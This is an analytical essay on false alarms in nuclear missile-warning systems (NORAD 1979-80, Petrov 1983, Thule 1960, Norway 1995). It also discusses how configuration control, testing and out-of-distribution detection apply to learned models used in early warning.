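The November alarm was possible because NORAD tested software on equipment that was also producing real warnings. Its officers knew this was a problem and had asked for a separate test computer, but the request failed for lack of funds. After the alarm, Brown banned anyone from connecting the test computer to the main system without notifying all concerned, and told Carter that this had eliminated the possibility of a repeat. Four months later, on 5 and 6 March 1980, test data went out as real twice more. First a radar's computer confused a simulated target with a real one, then a switch at a satellite ground station in Australia was in the wrong position. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) describes the precautions that made the second error obvious at once: 72 hours' notice to users, warning lights in the command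 centre and an open telephone line.

In June 1980 a 46-cent chip failed, and a choice about message format turned the failure into an attack warning. NORAD constantly sent a message to the other posts to check that the lines were working. It had the format of a real attack message, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip was in a device that prepared messages for transmission, and when it failed it replaced some of the zeros with 2s at random. NORAD's own display got its data by another route, so it did not show the false missiles, and its staff could not see what they were sending out. The explanation is not quite complete. Podvig notes that stray 2s do not account for the displays of six or 9,000 missiles, and Brown told Carter in July that NORAD had been unable to make the suspected circuit fail again.

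The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited federal agencies for Congress, examined the alarms in *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981). It attributed them to faulty procedures and too few software checks on outgoing messages, and judged the November and June failures preventable. NORAD changed the line check to an ordinary communications test message, added error-detecting codes, and installed a display of outgoing messages with an alarm that sounded if a real warning went out. NORAD's commander now released every outgoing warning message.

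The largest corrective measure was an off-site test facility in Colorado Springs, a working equivalent of the Cheyenne Mountain computers with no electrical or physical connection to them. It cost $16 million and began limited operation on 29 September 1980. Approvals normally took 12 to 18 months, but officials completed them in under two. By comparison, the whole computer programme had run $80–100 million over budget.

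Responsibility for the faults was much harder to establish. Hart and Goldwater found that the management of missile warning was split among four Air Force commands. GAO traced the computer programme's delays partly to the use of eight contractors under four contract offices, only one of which was at NORAD. It also attributed them to an order that NORAD use standard military computers, which did not suit its work. The senators complained that procurement rules guaranteed obsolete equipment, but GAO found no link between those rules and the alarms. Neither report names an individual at fault. GAO's 1985 testimony to Congress, *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*, reported that false events were still occurring despite the repairs.

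### Did the people or the cross-checks stop the alarms?

Officials credited people with catching the warning system's errors. Brown (1980), in *False Missile Alerts*, advised Carter to stress the "human safeguards" in the system, and Hart and Goldwater wrote that the human part had correctly evaluated what the electronic part got wrong. An earlier alarm supports this view. Odom (1979), in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, told Brzezinski that on 3 October 1979 a West Coast radar had reported with high confidence that a submarine-launched missile would land off Oregon. The rules technically required the Pentagon's duty officer to bring Brzezinski, Brown and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs into the call. The officers considered doing so but decided against it, and the object turned out to be a rocket body falling from orbit.

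But the officers' judgment depended partly on the system's design, apparently more in November 1979 than in June 1980. In June the displays were absurd, with missiles that had already landed and numbers that differed from post to post, so an alert officer might have dismissed them without any other evidence. In November the simulated attack was realistic and appeared at several posts together. Brown told Carter that the satellites and radars had detected nothing, which officers could check quickly only because engineers had given them a direct feed. Those cross-checks were probably the main reason the officers recognized the November alarm as false.

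Rules set in advance also caused much of the reaction. SAC no longer kept armed bombers in the air, and Brown explained that it therefore had to raise their alert status on any warning, "however unlikely". The duty controller followed that rule on 3 June, and the senators thought he was right to, since the aircraft would have only a few minutes to escape a real attack. SAC followed it again on 6 June, when NORAD was deliberately trying to reproduce the fault, which is much harder to defend. SAC then changed the rule so that, under most conditions, its duty officer had to compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor reports before alerting the crews. Officers had previously made this check at their own discretion.

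How dangerous the alarms were is still disputed. Hart and Goldwater wrote that the United States was in no way close to nuclear war in June, while GAO told Congress in 1985 that the forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". The senators seem right about those days, since every step was reversible and nobody called the president. The political scientist Scott Sagan, as summarised by the National Security Archive, asks what would have happened if a Soviet missile test had coincided with the false data, or if relations had been in crisis. The officers' best evidence that the alarms were false was that the sensors showed no missiles, and a real launch, even a test, would have removed that evidence. The Soviet training launch that led to a threat assessment conference came only eleven weeks before 3 June.

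Hart and Goldwater also worried about the opposite case, in which stray data came first and a real attack followed while the officers were still looking for the fault. They asked whether checklists could cover every scenario, or whether training could give controllers the right balance between checklist and judgement, but did not answer. Podvig thinks June 1980 showed how easily operators put the checklist ahead of their own judgement. The checklist had no option for a display that the operators did not trust, and apparently none of them felt free to invent one.

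## Changing warning software and learned models in service

NORAD's repairs after the 1980 alarms were all changes to a working warning system, and the 1979 alarm began while NORAD staff were testing new software. Such changes are unavoidable because sensors wear out, other countries build new missiles, and more satellites and debris make launches harder to pick out. People therefore exercise control by design for as long as a system runs, and a careless change can undo thresholds and cross-checks that earlier designers built in.

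### Configuration control step by step

Configuration control is the formal process by which an organisation proposes, tests, approves and records changes to a system. Suppose a radar reports a spent rocket stage as a missile whenever the stage's orbit brings it low over the horizon, and engineers want the software to ignore the stage. In ordinary engineering practice, they would follow these steps.

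1. *Baseline.* The organisation keeps an exact description of the approved system, including every program version, setting, machine and connection. Without it, nobody can say what a change has altered.
2. *Change request.* An engineer writes down the fault, the proposed rule and the reason for it.
3. *Impact analysis.* Engineers trace every other program that uses the same data. A rule that hides the rocket stage might also hide it from the staff who track satellites, or hide a real missile crossing the same patch of sky.
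4. *Regression test.* Testers run old recordings and simulated attacks through the new version to check that whatever worked before still works. They do this on separate equipment, which NORAD lacked in 1979.
5. *Independent check.* People who had no part in writing the change repeat the analysis and try to make the new version fail.
6. *Approval.* A board of users and engineers accepts the change, rejects it or asks for more evidence.
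7. *Record.* The organisation updates the baseline and files the request, the test results and the names of those who approved it.
8. *Rollback.* Operators keep the previous version ready and return to it if the new one misbehaves.

Strategic Command's 2011 instruction on missile warning relies on boards of this kind. Hayes quotes its promise of "strict control" over the system's architecture and operating procedures. The Missile Warning Functional Manager's Office exercises this control through Operations Review Boards and Configuration Control Boards, which have their own instructions. The office also argues for new warning equipment. It probably knows the system better than anyone, but it may end up overseeing upgrades it argued for, so the independent check is important.

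Impact analysis is difficult in this system because much of the equipment is shared. Theatre and strategic warning use the same satellite control station, so a change that theatre commanders want could also affect what the president hears. The system reports each event over a fast link and again over a slower link that is more likely to survive an attack, and software at the receiving centre deletes the second copy. If a programmer changed the message format on only one link, the software might fail to recognise the copy, and one missile would appear as two.

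No board can meet during an alarm to approve a software change, and crews on duty cannot correct the software themselves, so they can only use it or do without it. Two satellite control stations can run in parallel, one in charge and the other as backup, which would let engineers keep the previous software version ready at the backup station. If both stations lost the ability to process strategic warnings, crews would follow contingency rules that planners wrote beforehand. If the data lines or the computers in Cheyenne Mountain failed, sensor sites would report by voice.

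### A system its commander could not explain

A baseline lists the parts of a system but does not explain why they work so well together. According to the UPI news report *Stratcom commander* (Adamczyk, 2019), General John Hyten, then head of Strategic Command, told the Senate Armed Services Committee in February 2019 that he had never lost contact with any part of the nuclear forces, which showed how resilient the command system was. He added, "I really can't effectively explain that to you", because the system was 50 years old and had grown through many different pathways and structures.

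Hyten also asked how the country could replace an "old ancient thing that works so well" but would stop working in about a decade, the Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 23 No. 09* reports. He told the House Armed Services Committee that modernising the command system was his biggest concern, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nuclear C3 Upgrade Tops Modernization Priority List*.

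Hyten was answering a question about cyber threats, and a commander does not need to know every circuit, so it would be easy to make too much of his admission. But impact analysis depends on the explanation he could not give. If nobody knows which of the old pathways make the system resilient, nobody can be sure that removing one is harmless. The long record of unbroken contact is strong evidence about the system as it stood but rather weak evidence about any replacement.

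### What counts as a change in a learned model

A learned model is software whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from hand-written rules. Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, a primer from the Institute for Security and Technology, explain that missile-warning systems use rule-based AI to identify launches and trajectories, and that people then validate the results. Planners have historically preferred systems that are transparent, predictable and verifiable. Mishra and Reiner also stress that rule-based systems are deterministic, meaning the same input always gives the same output, but a trained neural network with fixed weights is usually deterministic too. The difference is that engineers can read a written rule and work out what it will do with an input they have never tried, which they generally cannot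 do with a large network.

A small retraining can change how a model treats events that engineers were not trying to affect. For example, a toy model has two weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and scores each event as 2 × heat + 1 × motion. It raises an alarm if the score is above 3. An oil-well fire with heat 2 and motion 0 scores 4 and causes a false alarm. Engineers retrain the model on many such fires, which lowers the weight on heat from 2 to 1.4. The fire now scores 2.8 and the false alarms stop. But a faint missile with heat 1 and motion 1.2, which used to score 3.2, now scores 2.6, so the model misses it. A hand-written rule that ignored heat from the site of that fire would not have changed the missile's score.

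With two weights, an engineer can spot the problem on paper. A large network may have millions, and its output for most inputs depends on many of them, so nobody can list every output that retraining has changed. Regression tests reveal changes only in the cases that someone thought to include.

The baseline of a learned model therefore has to cover more than program code:

- The *weights* determine the model's answers, so any new set of weights is a new version, even if the code is identical.
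- The *training data* determine the next set of weights. Adding examples or correcting labels is a change to the system, although it may look like filing.
- The *threshold* converts a score into an alarm, and moving it changes both error rates without touching the model.
- *Prompts* are the written instructions given to a language model with each request. Rewording a sentence can change the answers, and people who would never edit a program may feel free to edit a prompt.
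- *Upstream sensors* supply the inputs. A new satellite with a finer image can change the output of a model that nobody has touched.

The last of these may be the hardest to police. Mishra and Reiner describe Pathfinder, a NORAD capability that combines data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors. If owners updated each sensor once every two years, an input to Pathfinder would change about three times a week.

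### Frozen models, scheduled retraining and continuous learning

A frozen model keeps the same weights until someone formally replaces it. This suits configuration control because every hour of operation adds to the evidence about one fixed version. However, the model does not adapt as the world changes. Mishra and Reiner note that narrow AI, which is built for a single task, often needs retraining when its environment changes. A warning model can also meet inputs unlike anything in its training data at any time, even on its first day in service.

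With scheduled retraining, engineers produce a new version at set intervals, or when performance slips, and freeze it in between. Each version can go through all eight steps. Retraining keeps the model current with new rockets and ageing sensors, but the evidence about each version covers only its time in service.

A continuously learning model adjusts its weights as data arrive, so a board has no fixed version to approve, and last month's evidence applies to a model that has since changed. The board can approve only the learning procedure and its limits. Engineers could save copies for rollback, but they would first have to notice that the model had gone wrong and work out when. An adversary could also fly harmless missiles along a chosen path until the model learned to ignore them.

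Missile-warning systems detect plenty of real launches but, so far, no nuclear attack on the United States. If a model kept learning from whether each alarm had been an attack, the answer would always be no, and the model would drift towards never raising an alarm. Continuous learning therefore seems close to disqualifying for attack warning unless engineers confine it to narrow tasks such as estimating background noise. Shanahan (2025), a retired lieutenant general who once led the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, wrote in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that there was no evidence that anyone had yet fielded a true self-learning system, although he described development as rapid.

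### How long a test must run

Suppose the engineers want to show that a new version raises false alarms less often than once in 10,000 hours, the rate of the illustrative sensor in the discussion of thresholds. If false alarms come at random at an average rate of *r* an hour, the chance of seeing none in *T* hours is

P(no false alarms) = e^(−rT)

A version that only just fails the requirement has a false-alarm rate *r* of 1 in 10,000 per hour. The chance that it runs for 30,000 hours, or 3.4 years, without a false alarm is e^(−3), or about 5 per cent. If the engineers see no false alarms in that time, they can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is lower than 1 in 10,000 per hour. As a rule of thumb, the alarm-free test must last three times as long as the average interval between false alarms that the engineers want to claim, so they would need about 300 years to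 support a claim of less than one false alarm in a century.

These figures assume that no false alarms occur during the test. If one does, the engineers need about 47,000 hours of testing in total, or 5.4 years. Even a system with a true rate of one false alarm in 20,000 hours, half the permitted rate, would have only a 22 per cent chance of running for 30,000 hours without a false alarm. To have a 90 per cent chance of passing, a system would need a true rate of about one false alarm in 32 years.

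Retraining shortens the time available to observe each version in service. The table shows what a given period of service without any alarms would prove about a version.

| Time in service before the next version | Alarm-free hours | Longest interval between false alarms shown with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 730 | 10 days |
| 3 months | 2,190 | 1 month |
| 1 year | 8,760 | 4 months |
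| 3.4 years | 30,000 | 14 months |
| 10 years | 87,600 | 3.3 years |

A model retrained every month could thus run perfectly for years, and still no one could show from live operation alone that the current version will go more than ten days between false alarms. Running ten copies on the same data would not help, because they would all make the same mistakes.

The test for missed launches is much quicker. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a system detects at least 99 per cent of launches, engineers need it to detect 299 in a row. Hayes gives six to 20 missiles for an uneventful shift, so they could probably collect that many launches within a month. But most would be single missiles on test ranges or in regional wars. The attack that matters most would involve hundreds of missiles at once. Engineers can only simulate it, and the result depends on how well they imagined the attack.

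### When evidence may carry over to a new version

Engineers can often show that a change to hand-written software leaves most of the system alone, which lets them make repairs without gathering all their evidence about the system again. When NORAD changed the format of its line-check message in 1980, the change affected a stage of processing after the sensors detect missiles, so years of evidence about the sensors remained valid. This argument works only if the parts are separate and the engineers know how they are connected.

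Retraining a learned model usually changes weights that many inputs share, so engineers need evidence about how the new version itself handles the data. They can get it quickly by replaying old recordings, since a computer may process 3.4 years (about 30,000 hours) of stored sensor data in days or weeks. If the new version raises no false alarms on those recordings, engineers can estimate its false-alarm rate with the same calculation they would use for a live test.

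Testing a new version on recordings works only if the engineers stored the raw sensor data as well as the old version's alarms, and if the sensors and the background are still much as they were when the recordings were made. Engineers must also keep the recordings out of training, since a model trained on them may have learned that particular stretch of history. Choosing between candidate versions raises a similar problem. A version with a true rate of one false alarm in 10,000 hours has a 5 per cent chance of passing by luck. If developers tried 20 such versions and each passed or failed independently, the chance that at least one would pass is 64 per cent. A board that saw only the successful test would not know about the other attempts, so the change record should include the failures.

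As a further check, engineers can run the new version beside the old one on live data, with only the old one connected to the command posts, and investigate every event on which the two disagree. A few months of this will not prove a very low false-alarm rate, but it may well expose a fault in a new satellite's data that no recording contains.

### AI in American nuclear command systems

Public studies from 2025 and 2026 suggest that the organisations concerned have not settled how to assess such changes. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) summarises a February 2025 meeting in Washington of 30 people from government, think tanks, universities and foundations. The participants knew of no agreed American guidance or metrics for judging proposed uses of AI in NC3, or for comparing them with changes that need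 no AI. The meeting was unclassified, so secret guidance may exist, but executive branch officials attended.

The lack of a comparison matters because advocates often present AI as a way to give the president more time. The participants pointed out that there are other ways to gain time, some of which may be less risky. They also worried that faster analysis could encourage faster decisions and leave leaders with less time.

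The studies seem to disagree about how much AI is already in use. The Federation of American Scientists reports that the United States uses "classic", rule-based AI to fuse early-warning data and is probably exploring machine learning. Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems. The two accounts are mostly compatible if Shanahan meant newer, learned systems. The loose definition of AI is also a problem for regulators, because a rule about "AI" could cover 40-year-old tracking software or miss a retrained model that its owner calls analytics.

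Participants at the Washington meeting counted early warning among the lower-stakes uses. *On the Precipice* (Hays 2026) rates monitoring the health of warning sensors as low risk, but automated threat assessment by opaque or unverified models as high risk. (Peter L. Hays, a former Pentagon adviser on space policy, is not Peter Hayes of the Nautilus Institute.) Hays's division is more convincing because it depends on how people use the output. A model that predicts when an antenna will need repair can be wrong without much harm, but one that classifies signals as missiles shapes what the officers see.

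Hays found no explicit American policy decision to put AI into the critical decision points of nuclear command. For any AI that enters the system, he wants independent audits, attempts by outsiders to break it, and continuous monitoring for odd behaviour. He identifies proprietary software and excessive secrecy as obstacles. If a contractor will not release a model's weights and training data, for instance, independent checkers can test how the model behaves but cannot see how it came to behave that way.

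Shanahan is mainly concerned about systems outside nuclear command. Intelligence tools, conventional sensors and decision aids may use AI, and their output can reach nuclear commanders who do not know that a model helped produce it. Small errors could compound as they pass between systems. He wants leaders to commission maps of these influences and to require disclosure whenever generative AI contributes to assessments behind nuclear options.

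Configuration control does not fully address this concern because it covers only what is inside the baseline. American officers judge an alarm partly by the state of the world, and much of what they know about it comes from conventional intelligence. In the earlier illustration, a tenfold rise in the prior probability raised the chance that an alarm was real from 50 to 91 per cent. If an update to an intelligence model made a rival's troop movements look more threatening, officers' estimates could rise in the same way, even though the warning software was unchanged since the board approved it.

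### Planned changes to medical software

American medical device regulators have had to deal with learned models that need updating. A manufacturer normally has to return to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. In December 2022 Congress allowed the agency to approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device, which lets the manufacturer make the changes in the plan without a new application.

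In its guidance on AI software, the FDA asks manufacturers to describe the planned changes, provide a protocol for making them and assess their benefits and risks. In the protocol, the manufacturer must explain how it will collect data, retrain the model, test it against set criteria and deliver the update. If the retrained model fails the criteria, the manufacturer does not release it. The manufacturer takes any change outside the plan back to the FDA.

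Much of this could apply to warning systems. A plan might allow engineers to recalibrate a model whenever a replacement satellite of the same design enters service, provided the recalibrated model passes a fixed set of replays. It might also require a full board review for any change in what counts as a threat. Engineers and commanders could argue about the limits in advance, when no known fault needs an urgent fix.

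The comparison with FDA review of medical software fails for two reasons. A company that makes software for reading scans can usually find out later which patients had the disease and collect hundreds of confirmed cases, but nobody can do this for nuclear attacks. The FDA is also an outside body with the legal power to refuse a change, while Strategic Command both operates missile warning and runs the boards that review changes to it. An independent reviewer with the right clearances could provide some of the FDA's independence, but would still have no comparable set of confirmed cases.

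### Slow approval and old faults

One objection to strict change control is that it also keeps faulty software in service while a board reviews the repair. If a single fault had caused all the false messages that NORAD estimated in 1980, two to five more would have occurred during the usual 12 to 18 months needed to approve a repair, and people on duty would have had to catch each one.

Delay also causes less visible problems. Staff may develop unofficial workarounds for a known fault, and these never appear in the baseline. Engineers may save up many small corrections for one large release, which is harder to test than the same corrections made one at a time.

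But a quick repair may not work well. The rules the Pentagon introduced after November 1979 did not stop test data from going out as real twice more within four months. Age can also protect a system. According to Adamczyk, Hyten told the senators that cyber threats to the old command system were "fairly minimal" and that modern replacements could be more vulnerable.

The objection is strongest against a process that treats every change alike. Turning off a faulty output, or adding a check that can only hold back a message until a person reviews it, usually carries less risk than retraining a model that decides what to report, and a board can approve the lower-risk changes within days. Approval still requires judgement, because a held message might be a real warning. When a fault must wait, the board can record who decided to leave it in place, for how long, and what the crews should do in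 the meantime. Officers then at least know which reports to distrust, and an inquiry can identify who made the decision.

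## The Soviet false alarm of 1983 and events designers did not foresee

Officers identified the false alarms at NORAD by checking satellites and radars, which had detected nothing. The Soviet false alarm of 26 September 1983 came from a satellite, and the duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, had very little independent evidence to check it against.

### How sunlight became five missiles

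Ground radars could give Soviet leaders perhaps 15 minutes' warning of an attack. To extend this to about 30 minutes, the Soviet Union had recently added satellites called Oko ("eye") to its warning system. Nine of them took turns watching the American missile fields. Each followed a long, narrow orbit that took it about 32,000 km above northern Europe once a day. From there it viewed the missile fields at a shallow angle, near the edge of the Earth's disk.

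Forden and colleagues inferred the reasons for this geometry from physics, orbits and published information. A missile would climb into view against black space, where its hot exhaust would stand out. Sunlight reflected from low clouds would cross a long stretch of air, which absorbs the infrared wavelengths that exhaust gives off. The satellites therefore could not detect a missile until it had climbed out of the lower atmosphere, so the designers accepted a delay of roughly a minute in detecting each launch in exchange for fewer false alarms.

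Shortly after midnight in Moscow, the satellite Cosmos 1382 was near the top of its orbit, in line with Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, the main American missile field, and the Sun beyond it. There were probably high clouds above Malmstrom, over most of the air that absorbs light. Clouds normally scatter light in all directions, but this alignment, which was possible so close to the autumn equinox, made them act as mirrors. The satellite's sensors picked up the glare, and the computers reported a launch, then four more as other clouds began to reflect the light.

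Forden and colleagues call the part of their explanation about the clouds a guess, but it fits what the Soviet Union did next. In 1984 it apparently began keeping a backup satellite over the eastern Atlantic, so that at least one of two very different viewing angles would always be free of reflections. If the explanation is right, the alarm came from a precaution, because the edge-on view that the designers had chosen to exclude sunlight produced an exceptionally strong reflection that night.

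### What Petrov knew and what he reported

Petrov commanded a shift at Serpukhov-15, the satellite control centre south of Moscow. In the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), he recalled a siren, a red screen with the word "launch", and a computer that rated the alert's reliability as "highest". After the fifth reported launch, the display changed to "missile strike". His instructions were to base his report on the computer readouts. The system's designers took pride in having computers make the assessment.

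In a 2004 interview printed by the Sun Journal, an American newspaper, Petrov described calling his superiors and telling them firmly that there was no attack. The BBC article also describes him telephoning the duty officer at army headquarters to report a malfunction, although it opens, like many accounts, by saying he broke the rules by keeping the alarm to himself. Forden and colleagues think the computers may already have sent the warnings to the General Staff, because Petrov remembered its officers calling him for more information. He could not change the threshold or the display, only add his own assessment to the alarm.

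Petrov gave several reasons for doubting the alert. He had been trained to expect hundreds of missiles in an American first strike, not five. He also found it suspicious that the targets had passed all 28 or 29 of the system's checks. A separate group of specialists, whom his instructions treated as a support service, told him that they had registered no missiles. That evidence may have been weak, since Chatham House, a London research institute, describes poor weather that ruled out visual confirmation.

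Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* (2000) quotes Petrov's best-known explanation, "I had a funny feeling in my gut". The feeling rested on a good deal of technical knowledge. Chatham House reports that he had spent several weeks debugging the main computer, that the system had been in service for only about a year and that many of its satellites had already failed. According to the Sun Journal, he had also written the emergency protocol. He knew how far to trust the system's highest rating, and he did not think the system could properly give it under those conditions.

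Petrov told the BBC that he was the only officer in his team with a civilian education and that a colleague would have confirmed the attack. The Sun Journal describes him as a military engineer trained in Kiev, so he probably exaggerated the contrast, but his technical background was unusual. He was on duty only because a colleague had fallen ill, so human control during the crisis worked partly because of a staffing change that the system's designers had not planned.

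The Sun Journal reports that a military panel later found many other faults in the system and blamed assembly technicians in Moldova. The defence minister had a stern talk with the chief designer. Petrov received a reprimand for not filling in his logbook, and he believed that the investigators had wanted to make him the scapegoat. He later said that if he had been decorated, someone else would have had to take the blame, above all the eminent academics who had spent enormous sums developing the system. The state kept the incident secret until the 1990s, so nobody had to answer for it in public.

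### Did Petrov prevent a war?

In the popular account, Petrov alone prevented a nuclear launch. The BBC article supports this account by describing a Soviet protocol of answering a nuclear attack with nuclear weapons, and a political climate in which retaliation was almost certain. Three weeks before the false alarm, Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner, and Soviet leaders seriously feared an American first strike. Bruce Blair, an American expert on nuclear command, believed that the leaders would have retaliated if they had received a report of an attack and had only a couple of minutes to decide.

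The opposing view is that an alarm could at most have led the General Staff to issue a preliminary command, which readied the forces for a launch order. Soviet planners had built their forces to absorb an attack and strike back with the missiles that survived. In the 1980s they were working towards an option to launch while an attack was under way, but that too would have required nuclear explosions on Soviet soil first. At least three command centres stood above Petrov's: those of the early-warning army, the Air Defence Forces and the General Staff. The radars would also have detected no warheads.

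The second view is more convincing on the narrow question of a launch, because the popular account assumes an American-style option to fire on warning. But the higher officers and the radars were a less certain protection than that view suggests. According to Podvig (1994), the Soviet Union never completed its radar network and so could not strictly practise dual phenomenology, which made the satellites more important. If Petrov had confirmed the attack, the officers above him would have received an alarm with the top reliability rating, endorsed by the people who knew the system best.

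A preliminary command would have been dangerous too, because the United States might have raised its own alert if American intelligence had noticed Soviet forces preparing to launch in the autumn of 1983. Petrov discredited the alarm before anyone acted on it, though he probably did not stop a nuclear launch. He told the BBC that he did not consider himself a hero and had been doing his job.

### The Moon over Greenland

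The United States had its own unforeseen event in 1960, soon after its first missile-warning radar site began operating at Thule in Greenland. The radars detected the Moon rising over the horizon in the direction from which Soviet missiles would come. Wright (2015) writes in *The Moon and Nuclear War* that NORAD received signals of a massive attack with a certainty of 99.9 per cent.

Sources disagree on the date of the alarm and on much of what followed. Stone and Banner's *Radars for the Detection and Tracking of Ballistic Missiles, Satellites, and Planets* dates it to 6 September, but Wright gives 5 October and other accounts also put it in October. Time's *Reaching for the Moon* describes a "frantic flap" and bombers poised on runways. *BMEWS*, a technician's memoir of Thule (McManus, 1996), says NORAD's staff locked the doors of Cheyenne Mountain for several hours, which cannot be right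 because NORAD did not move into the mountain until the mid-1960s.

Stone and Banner give the clearest account of the check. Staff at the command centre had to confirm the warning by telephone with the radar site before anyone alerted the president or the bombers. An Air Force captain at Thule asked for time, switched off the transmitter in the sector producing the alarms, and found that the echoes stopped. A missile's echoes would have stopped too, so this does not quite explain how he identified the Moon. The timing of the echoes would have identified it, because a radar pulse takes about 2.6 seconds to reach the Moon and return, but only 0.03 seconds for a missile at the radar's maximum range of 4,800 km.

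Engineers used the same difference to fix the problem. They made the radar change frequency about every two seconds, so that the receiver was already listening on another frequency when an echo came back from the Moon. McManus adds that operators switched this on when they expected moonrise and that it left the receivers slightly out of tune, so the precaution slightly reduced the radar's performance.

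### The rocket from Norway

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a Black Brant XII rocket from the island of Andøya to study the northern lights. The Norwegian foreign ministry had sent neighbouring countries, including Russia, a letter on 21 December giving the launch site, the expected impact areas and a launch window of about four weeks. Chatham House found conflicting explanations of what happened to the letter, one of which is that the Russian foreign ministry never passed it to the military. The radar operators at Olenegorsk, in the Russian Arctic, apparently knew nothing about the launch.

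Forden and colleagues compared the rocket's flight with that of a Trident, an American submarine-launched missile. The rocket had dropped its first two stages before it rose into the radar's view. Its third stage trailed behind at about the distance and speed of a Trident's discarded first stage. The fourth stage climbed much as a Trident's second stage does, and the rocket shed its nosecone at a similar height. It was flying away from Russia, but across the path that American land-based missiles would take to Moscow. It could have been a single missile sent ahead to set off nuclear explosions at high altitude and blind the radars.

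Russian satellites showed no launches from the American missile fields, which made a larger attack from land unlikely but did not rule out an attack by submarines. Russian officers reportedly tracked the rocket for about ten minutes, until it was near its highest point, before they ended the alert. President Boris Yeltsin is often reported to have activated his nuclear briefcase during those minutes. Chatham House notes another version, in which officials staged the activation the next day to show that the forces were ready.

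### Can designers provide for what they cannot list?

A warning system classifies an event by comparing it with descriptions that people wrote beforehand. Some combinations of circumstances that nobody described will match the description of an attack, so no set of rules can exclude every false alarm. People often cite the three cases as proof.

But the cases also show that someone may already know about an event that others call unforeseeable. US Army engineers had bounced radar signals off the Moon in 1946, and Stone and Banner report that researchers used the prototype for the Thule tracking radars in pioneering experiments on detecting the Moon. The Russian foreign ministry had, or should have had, a letter about the rocket. Only the reflections of 1983 depended on an alignment that a careful engineer might easily have missed. Some failures of foresight therefore come from not asking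 the right colleague. Designers can reduce these failures but not eliminate them, because nobody knows in advance which of many known facts will matter.

Designers can also write a rule that covers an event without describing its cause. The system might have an "unknown" category for signals that fit neither an attack nor anything harmless, or a safe default, which is a cautious action it takes when the evidence is incomplete. It might also require a second sensor, or a delay before anyone acts. The table shows how each would probably have worked.

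| Provision | Thule, 1960 | Soviet satellites, 1983 | Norwegian rocket, 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Unknown" category | Success: the speeds and angles did not fit a missile | Failure: the signals passed every check | Probable failure: the radar data closely matched a Trident |
| Safe default | Success: staff had to confirm the warning by telephone before alerting the bombers | Success if the system had marked a handful of launches as unconfirmed | Unclear: a blinding attack needs only one missile |
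| Second sensor | Success with an infrared satellite, but another radar might also have detected the Moon | Success: radars would have detected nothing, though only some minutes later | Partial success: satellites ruled out land-based missiles but not submarines |
| Delay | Success: the captain had time for his test | Success: no missiles arrived | Success, but it took about ten minutes |

The "unknown" category works only if the system can detect that an event is unusual. McManus writes that the Moon's echoes did not fit the computer's model of a threat but overwhelmed it with their number, so a simple rule for nonsensical data could have helped. In 1983 the signals resembled missiles more closely than Petrov thought signals from real missiles could. He found them odd because he knew how the system usually behaved, and its software had no description of that behavior.

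Designers could, however, have written some of Petrov's reasoning into the software. Chatham House notes that early-warning algorithms can take account of the number of incoming missiles. Podvig (2002), in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*, judges that the system could detect a massive attack but was unreliable for individual launches, so treating small numbers as doubtful would have lost little. With the threshold of 11 launches in Turner's example, five would not have triggered a warning. But in 1995 Russian officers worried about a single missile that might blind their radars, and a rule that ignored small numbers would have dismissed it. Petrov's argument that nobody starts a war with five missiles was reasonable, but it was not certain to hold in every case.

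A second sensor and a delay are more robust, because neither depends on anyone recognising the cause of the false alarm, but both have drawbacks. Forden and colleagues calculated that a submarine missile fired from the Atlantic could destroy Moscow less than ten minutes after the radars first detected it. In such an attack, the wait that cleared up the 1995 alarm would have used all the available time. Sensors also wear out. In the *Blog archive* of a website on Russian nuclear forces, a heading from December 2025 describes Russia's warning satellites as "not in good shape", although another from four days later reads that they "may not be dead yet".

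The easiest precaution would have been to pass on the letter. With a list of planned launches, like the one American staff prepare, the staff at Olenegorsk would probably have recognized the possible Trident as a scheduled experiment. Chatham House notes that Russia and Norway still have no notification system like the one that links Russia and the United States.

### Unfamiliar inputs in learned models

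A learned model faces the same difficulty, and often gives no sign that an event is unlike anything in its training data. The toy model from the discussion of software changes can show why. After retraining, it scored each event as 1.4 × heat + 1 × motion and raised an alarm above 3. Engineers commonly convert such a score into a confidence between 0 and 1:

confidence = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(3 − score))

The model gives the oil-well fire, which scores 2.8, a confidence of 45 per cent that it is a missile, and the faint missile, which scores 2.6, a confidence of 40 per cent. If sunlight reflected from a cloud produced heat of 10 and no motion, the score would be 14 and the confidence 99.998 per cent, even though nothing in the training data had heat above 3. That confidence is far higher than the model gives to the kinds of event it was trained on.

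The formula measures how far an event lies from the boundary between "missile" and "not a missile", not how much it resembles the training examples. Large networks are more complicated, but many common designs also extend their scores in straight lines beyond the data, so an extreme input often gets extreme confidence. The "highest" rating on Petrov's screen had a similar weakness. It indicated that the signals had passed the system's own checks, but not whether those checks suited the event.

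Researchers call the attempt to catch such inputs out-of-distribution detection, which is a version of the "unknown" category. The usual method scores how familiar each input is, based on the model's uncertainty or on how far the input lies from the training examples in the model's internal representation. Engineers set a cut-off, and the system refers anything beyond it to a person.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that a classifier trained only on familiar categories cannot be expected to recognise unfamiliar ones. A model that separates cats from dogs may confidently mislabel an aeroplane if the picture has features that distinguish the two animals. Larger models, more data and training on examples of outliers did not remove the underlying problem. The paper also finds basic limitations in methods that model the data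 directly. It concerns machine learning in general, not missile warning, but a model trained to separate missiles from fires could make the same mistake with a cloud that shines like a missile.

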